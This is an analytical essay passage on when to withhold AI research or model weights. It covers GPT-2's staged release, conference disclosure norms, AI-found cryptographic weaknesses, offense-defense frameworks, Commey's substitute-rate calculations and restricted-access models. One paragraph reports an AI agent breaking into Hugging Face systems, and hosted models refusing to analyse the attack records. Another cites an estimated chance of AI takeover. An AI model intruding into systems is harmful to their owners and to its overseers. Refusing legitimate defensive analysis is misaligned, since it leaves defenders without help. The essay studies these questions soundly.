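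Replication weakened the case for waiting more than anything else. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. None of them had released a full-sized version. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter model online. They had rebuilt the training data from Reddit links and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. Connor Leahy, another independent programmer, had also planned to release a replication but decided against it to help establish a norm of restraint.

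OpenAI's decision therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. For most of the three months before the final release, anyone could already download a similar model.

The lack of observed misuse cannot show whether the six-month delay did any good. GPT-2 may have been harmless and the delay needless. The delay may have given people time to prepare. Spammers may also have used the smaller models unnoticed, which is quite possible because detectors are so unreliable. There is nothing to compare the outcome with, because no one released the full model in February. The delay did produce useful measurements of readers and detectors, although outside researchers might have produced more if they had had the model.

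### How other developers chose

Several developers faced the same decision in 2019. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, to study how to detect them. They withheld the largest version at first, partly because of OpenAI's argument. But their own results supported release, because they showed that a defender without a copy of the generator was at a disadvantage. Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, while the best other detectors were 73% accurate.

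Hugging Face, a company that makes tools for language models, put a chatbot based on GPT-2 online, explained how someone could misuse it, and kept the large model private. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, on the grounds that models of that size were already public. Salesforce, by contrast, released the full weights of CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, in September after consulting the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, universities and civil society groups. Salesforce attached a code of conduct but had little means of enforcing it once people had the weights.

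AI21's reasoning is sensible for any single release, but it makes restraint hard to sustain. Each published model raises the level of capability that the next developer can call harmless, so a single developer who disagrees with holding back can raise it for everyone.

Staged release also depends on good security. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access, planning to release the weights afterward. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later. OpenAI moved to hosted access for GPT-3 in 2020 and did not release the weights. When it introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose even the model's size, citing both competition and safety. Crootof had warned in 2019 that developers might use safety as a pretext for commercial secrecy. When a company gives both reasons, outsiders cannot tell how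 much each one counted.

### Norms on paper

The GPT-2 dispute led to some shared guidance. OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner on publication norms in 2019 and then began a joint project on them. In 2021 the Partnership recommended that researchers disclose more about the possible consequences of their work, that laboratories consider those consequences early, and that conferences take them into account in peer review. These recommendations resemble what the National Research Council had asked of biologists in 2004, but the Partnership had no funding agency behind it and could not require anyone to follow them.

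Conferences have more power, because AI researchers' careers depend on getting papers into them. NeurIPS, one of the largest, required a statement of broader impacts in 2020 and replaced it the next year with a checklist. On the 2025 checklist, authors had to say whether their paper discussed harmful as well as beneficial effects, and whether they had put safeguards in place before releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They could answer "no" if they explained why. They also had to say whether they provided open access to code and data, so a researcher who withheld either for safety had to justify departing from the conference's norm of openness.

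ICML, another leading conference, asks for an impact statement but supplies a stock sentence for authors who think nothing needs highlighting. Many papers copy it word for word. The sentence is probably accurate for most of them, since most machine-learning papers pose no special danger, but reviewers cannot tell from it whether the authors thought about misuse at all. These forms also reach reviewers after the work is done, and often after the authors have posted it online, which is the problem the NSABB had with Fouchier's results.

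Careful authors in computer security now go further. For example, when Guan, Blanchard and colleagues demonstrated a new kind of worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), they put their discussion of dual use before the introduction. There they identify who might be affected, weigh the benefits of publishing against the harms, and explain what they left out, in line with the ethics guidance of the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

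The research team began taking precautions before writing anything. They left out features that would help the worm hide, because they could show that the threat was real without them. They ran their experiments on an isolated network, sought advice from university offices and informed several Canadian government bodies. The public paper omits parts of the worm's design, and only the team has the code and the experimental data. The team plans to publish the test environment so that others can work on defences, and the university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request the code.

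This comes close to the partial publication that Miller and Selgelid recommended. It also addresses the problem that prevented redaction of the bird flu papers, which was how to decide who may see the missing details. Fourteen years later, one university is building a system to decide this for one paper. Until it works, other scientists cannot fully check the results. The team took advice but concluded for itself that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks.

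### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

The most consequential case so far concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other was on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

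Later findings did affect systems in use. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

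Defenders have a remedy, which they lacked against GPT-2's fake news. They can switch to the new post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. These are encryption and signature methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for national security systems to switch immediately, and eight technology companies urged everyone else to hurry. A public warning was necessary because few organisations would undertake such a large job without one.

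Because of the warning, a skilled attacker also now knows that there is something to find and roughly where to look. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the findings. He advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, the two methods behind most secure web traffic and banking, could be at risk. Withholding the methods still makes the search harder, so the companies' compromise seems reasonable, although it can only delay attackers.

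Holding back such discoveries may not give organisations enough time to move their systems. Two laboratories made such discoveries independently, which suggests that a third could. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will be slower. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a Chinese laboratory could have similar abilities before the switch is complete.

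### Withholding results or stopping research

Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirms that the Trump administration asked for a pause but says it is unclear whether every laboratory agreed. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

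Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, objects to treating the two requests as the same. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to fix them, but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and she doubts that a few laboratories or one country can keep mathematics to themselves. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

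Her case is strong if rivals are close behind, because defenders could then lose their lead during a pause. It is weaker if the concern is theft. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the laboratories' work, but China cannot steal results that the laboratories have not produced. A pause also makes more sense for a few weeks, while officials prepare a warning, than as a lasting policy. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months.

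The NSA is now considering lasting rules. Geo News reports that these could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses, and give the agency the first look at significant findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. Some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

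Miller and Selgelid's worry about government secrecy applies especially to the NSA, which protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Learning of a weakness before others do helps it do both. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

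## When does withholding research or model weights reduce harm?

The disputes over GPT-2 and over the internet's cryptography both depended partly on whether attackers would soon learn the same things anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, include this among the questions for a researcher to answer before publishing. They compare how much a publication would help people cause harm with how much it would help others prevent it. They leave out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and economic growth. A researcher could therefore accept their analysis, conclude that a paper will make misuse somewhat worse, and still have good reason to publish it.

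### What attackers and defenders gain

How much publication helps attackers depends partly on counterfactual possession, which means whether they would obtain the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from other attackers. If they would, publication gives them little. It also depends on whether they can use the knowledge. They have to come across the research, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which may take a great deal of money and skill. Research meant for defence can help them too, because someone who knows how a detection system works can design an attack to evade it.

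Publication makes the most difference to people of middling ability, who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on what a laboratory releases. An original idea helps highly skilled groups that were close to finding it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could write their own from the paper. Model weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

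Publication helps defenders only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it. A defence must also exist, someone must look for it, and it must reach everyone at risk at a tolerable cost. A public warning achieves little if the danger was already obvious or people can do nothing about it.

### A software flaw, a pathogen and an AI model

Publishing software flaws is usually reasonable. Attackers have a fair chance of finding them anyway, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries. The developer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Researchers who find a flaw therefore commonly warn the developer, wait, and then publish.

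That custom suits dangerous pathogens much less well, because scientists have no vaccine for some viruses, including HIV. Publication is easier to defend when a treatment could follow within a reasonable time. Physical locks raise a similar difficulty. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys.

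Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had borrowed the customs of computer security without checking whether they suited AI. OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the software term for telling a product's maker about a flaw before making it public. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he released his own team's model, he said that such models were dangerous and that defenders therefore needed access, as in information security.

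Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that publishing AI research is comparable to publishing software flaws, because misuse of AI often exploits social habits instead of code. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. A system to detect fake voices might have to monitor calls, and it would sometimes flag genuine callers. When Grover's developers used their detector to filter the model's fake articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch, unless the detector trained on many of them. The defenders are also often large technology companies, which are the most likely to discover a paper's contents for themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing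 software flaws does.

AI models now find software flaws, and a patch can fix each one, so computer security is a better guide to this use of AI than to generating fake text or voices. But releasing a model that finds flaws is different from publishing one flaw, because people can keep using the model to look for more after that flaw is patched.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

In judging how much a publication would help attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe consider what attackers could discover for themselves, but they exclude the chance that another research group will publish the same result. If every group excused itself because others might publish, all of them would publish, and each could truthfully say that its own paper made little difference. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Connor Leahy applied something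 like this test when he withheld his copy of GPT-2.

The test is a good guide for anyone who can set rules for a whole field, such as a conference, funding agency or government. It is less convincing for a single laboratory that knows a rival will publish next month regardless. Holding back would briefly deprive defenders of the knowledge and hardly delay attackers. It might still strengthen a norm, but Leahy's restraint did not stop two other programmers from releasing their version.

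### The case for and against open weights

These arguments matter most for open-weight models, because nobody can undo a release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe the benefits of open weights in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Researchers outside the large laboratories can study a model's inner workings, which some safety research requires, and can repeat an experiment without worrying that the developer will retire the model. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patients' data private. Small companies can build products without paying to train a model, which would have cost about $6 million for Meta's Llama 2 models at early 2024 prices. More people also get to decide what a model may do. However, some research needs the training data as well, and open weights do little to reduce the power of the few companies that make the chips.

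Local control can also help defenders in an emergency. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems, and OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The company completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines.

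The case against releasing model weights is that the developer permanently loses the control it has with hosted access, and anyone can remove the safeguards. How much this matters depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools and information. Kapoor and colleagues proposed assessing it in six steps: naming the threat and who would carry it out, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence that open models make things worse, judging how easily defences could adapt, and stating the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete.

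"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in early 2024, assessed the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology. It rated this risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. It rated the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made such images easy for non-experts to create, could run on a laptop, and had already led to clear harm.

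NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, adopted the same idea that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from models already released. The agency found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to permanently rule out restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

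NTIA's assessment said that no current model gave people more help with biological or chemical weapons than the internet did, but less than a year later Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Opus 4, might give significant help of this kind. NTIA had noted that evidence of a danger might appear only after developers had released a dangerous model. The third condition also has the same weakness as AI21's reasoning in 2019, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. NTIA did say that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

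### Tiers, audits and an estimate of deaths

Several proposals since then lie between full release and none. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends tiered release, in which developers must show stronger evidence of safety before opening a more capable model. Most models could stay open, but only approved researchers could download the weights of the most capable ones, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. This applies Miller and Selgelid's third option to weights, but one careless or dishonest recipient could make them public. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, in 2023, as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce.

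Developers also have no common standard for the tiers. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

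*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, prioritizes leaving dangerous material out of the training data and giving auditors full access so they can test the worst that a modified version of a model could do. Leaving the material out appears to last better than adding safeguards after training, but the institute says that no current method guarantees safety.

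In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considered AI models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing their weights would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, compared with limiting such abilities to well-guarded hosted models. Most of that average comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He put the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll would be 30,000 deaths a year, so his total requires either a chance nearer 0.3% or a worse pandemic. He calls the estimate quite uncertain.

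Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh these deaths. He puts the chance that AI systems will escape human control and take over at roughly 30%, and he expects open weights to reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and showing the public what AI can do. He does not campaign for release, because the benefit is so uncertain, and he thinks it would probably be wrong to release models that could greatly speed up AI research. He would consider release harmful if it did not affect the risk of takeover, so anyone who accepts his other figures but thinks that risk is small should conclude that release does more harm than good. One critic replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and worked mostly with small ones, which are less dangerous to release. Greenblatt accepts that the benefit would shrink if companies gave outside researchers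 better access to closed models.

### Who gets delayed?

Commey models some of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors mathematically. He distinguishes capable attackers, such as states and organised criminals, from opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. If a laboratory withholds a model, capable attackers may steal it, buy access through intermediaries or use a rival's model instead. Defenders look for substitutes too, but many have less money and fewer options.

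Suppose each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate. The chance that a group still has none after *t* years is then exp(−rate × *t*). Release gives everyone the model immediately, so the amount it adds at that date, as a share of the model's full capability, equals the chance that the group would still have gone without. Commey's illustrative rates give these results after one year:

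| Group | Substitutes found per year | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Very long | Near 0 | Nearly 1 |

On these figures, withholding the model hinders opportunists most, then defenders, and least of all the capable attackers it is meant to stop. Whether release is a good idea therefore depends heavily on how many opportunists there are and how much harm each could do, which the rates do not measure.

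The comparison between defenders and capable attackers is also sensitive to its assumptions. It assumes that the model is equally useful to both. If it were about 28% more useful to attackers, release would add as much to them as to defenders after one year. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2, release would add 0.82 to attackers and only 0.22 to defenders. Commey chose the rates for illustration rather than measuring them. He also assumes that a group has either a complete substitute or none, that its chances of finding one stay the same over time, and that one group's success doesn't affect another's. A public leak would violate the last assumption because it would supply every group at once.

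His rates include models that rivals release, which Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore. If rivals' releases accounted for half of the attackers' rate, and every developer agreed to hold back, the rate would fall to 0.475 and a release would add 0.62 to attackers instead of 0.39. So a laboratory acting alone and a government making rules for all laboratories could reasonably reach different decisions about the same model.

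Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK institute's finding that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber abilities. If that gap persists, opportunists will eventually get similar abilities from a rival's open model, so the last row of the table exaggerates what one release gives them. They would also need the hardware to run a model they download. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, the open-weight model it released in July 2026.

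Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, counting broader benefits and lasting harms. Open release with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. The share for controlled access rose to 32% when he widened the range of assumptions and fell to 8% when he narrowed it. The percentages therefore depend on the assumptions he chose and are not the odds that a policy is right. Assumptions about opportunistic misuse made a particularly large difference. Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of cases when such misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% when it was in the highest.

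### A head start for defenders

Early access helps only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public gets the model. Suppose defenders deploy protection at a rate of 2 a year, which means an average of six months, and the early-access period also lasts six months. Attackers find substitutes at 0.95 a year, as before. The two rates add up to 2.95, and the chance that defenders finish in time is:

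(2 ÷ 2.95) × (1 − exp(−2.95 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.68 × 0.77 ≈ 0.52

The 0.68 is the chance that defenders finish before attackers, and the 0.77 is the chance that at least one of them finishes within six months. Defenders therefore finish first within the six months about 52% of the time, attackers do so about 25% of the time, and neither finishes in the remaining 23%.

Extending the period to a year would raise the chance of success to 64%, and an endless period would raise it only to 68%. Doubling the speed of deployment while keeping the six-month period would raise it to 74%. Under these assumptions, a laboratory would do better to help defenders install protection than to lengthen the period. The deployment rate is again illustrative, and Commey's own starting value of 2.5 gives about 60%. The calculation also models one typical defender and ignores leaks from people with early access, so it does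 not show how much of the world would be safe.

### Restricted access in practice

Anthropic initially limited access to its most capable models and kept some restrictions after a public release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company at first let only a handful of organisations use a Mythos-class model, because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, in June 2026, it released a version called Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a user raises certain dangerous topics with Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards lifted.

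The current versions follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic publishes neither model's weights. The defenders' advantage need not end when the public gets a version, as the early-access period does in Commey's calculation, because Anthropic can still monitor use and withdraw access. But the advantage lasts only while the safeguards work and attackers have no adequate substitute, and defenders who never apply or are turned down do not get it.

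Approved defenders also have to use their access to protect systems. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Software makers issued patches at a record rate over the summer, which suggests that deployment was speeding up, but a patch protects only the people who install it.

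In November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It blamed hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers can therefore misuse models whether the weights are released or withheld, but a company that discovers resold access can close the account. The NCSC did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access.

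The report weakens Kapoor and colleagues' reassuring assessment of cybersecurity, which depends on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. It does not show that open models are finding new flaws, because the NCSC said attackers were exploiting known weaknesses. Restricting Mythos 5.2 can do little about such attacks, because cheaper models are already good enough for them. The restriction could still delay attackers who need a stronger model to find unknown flaws.
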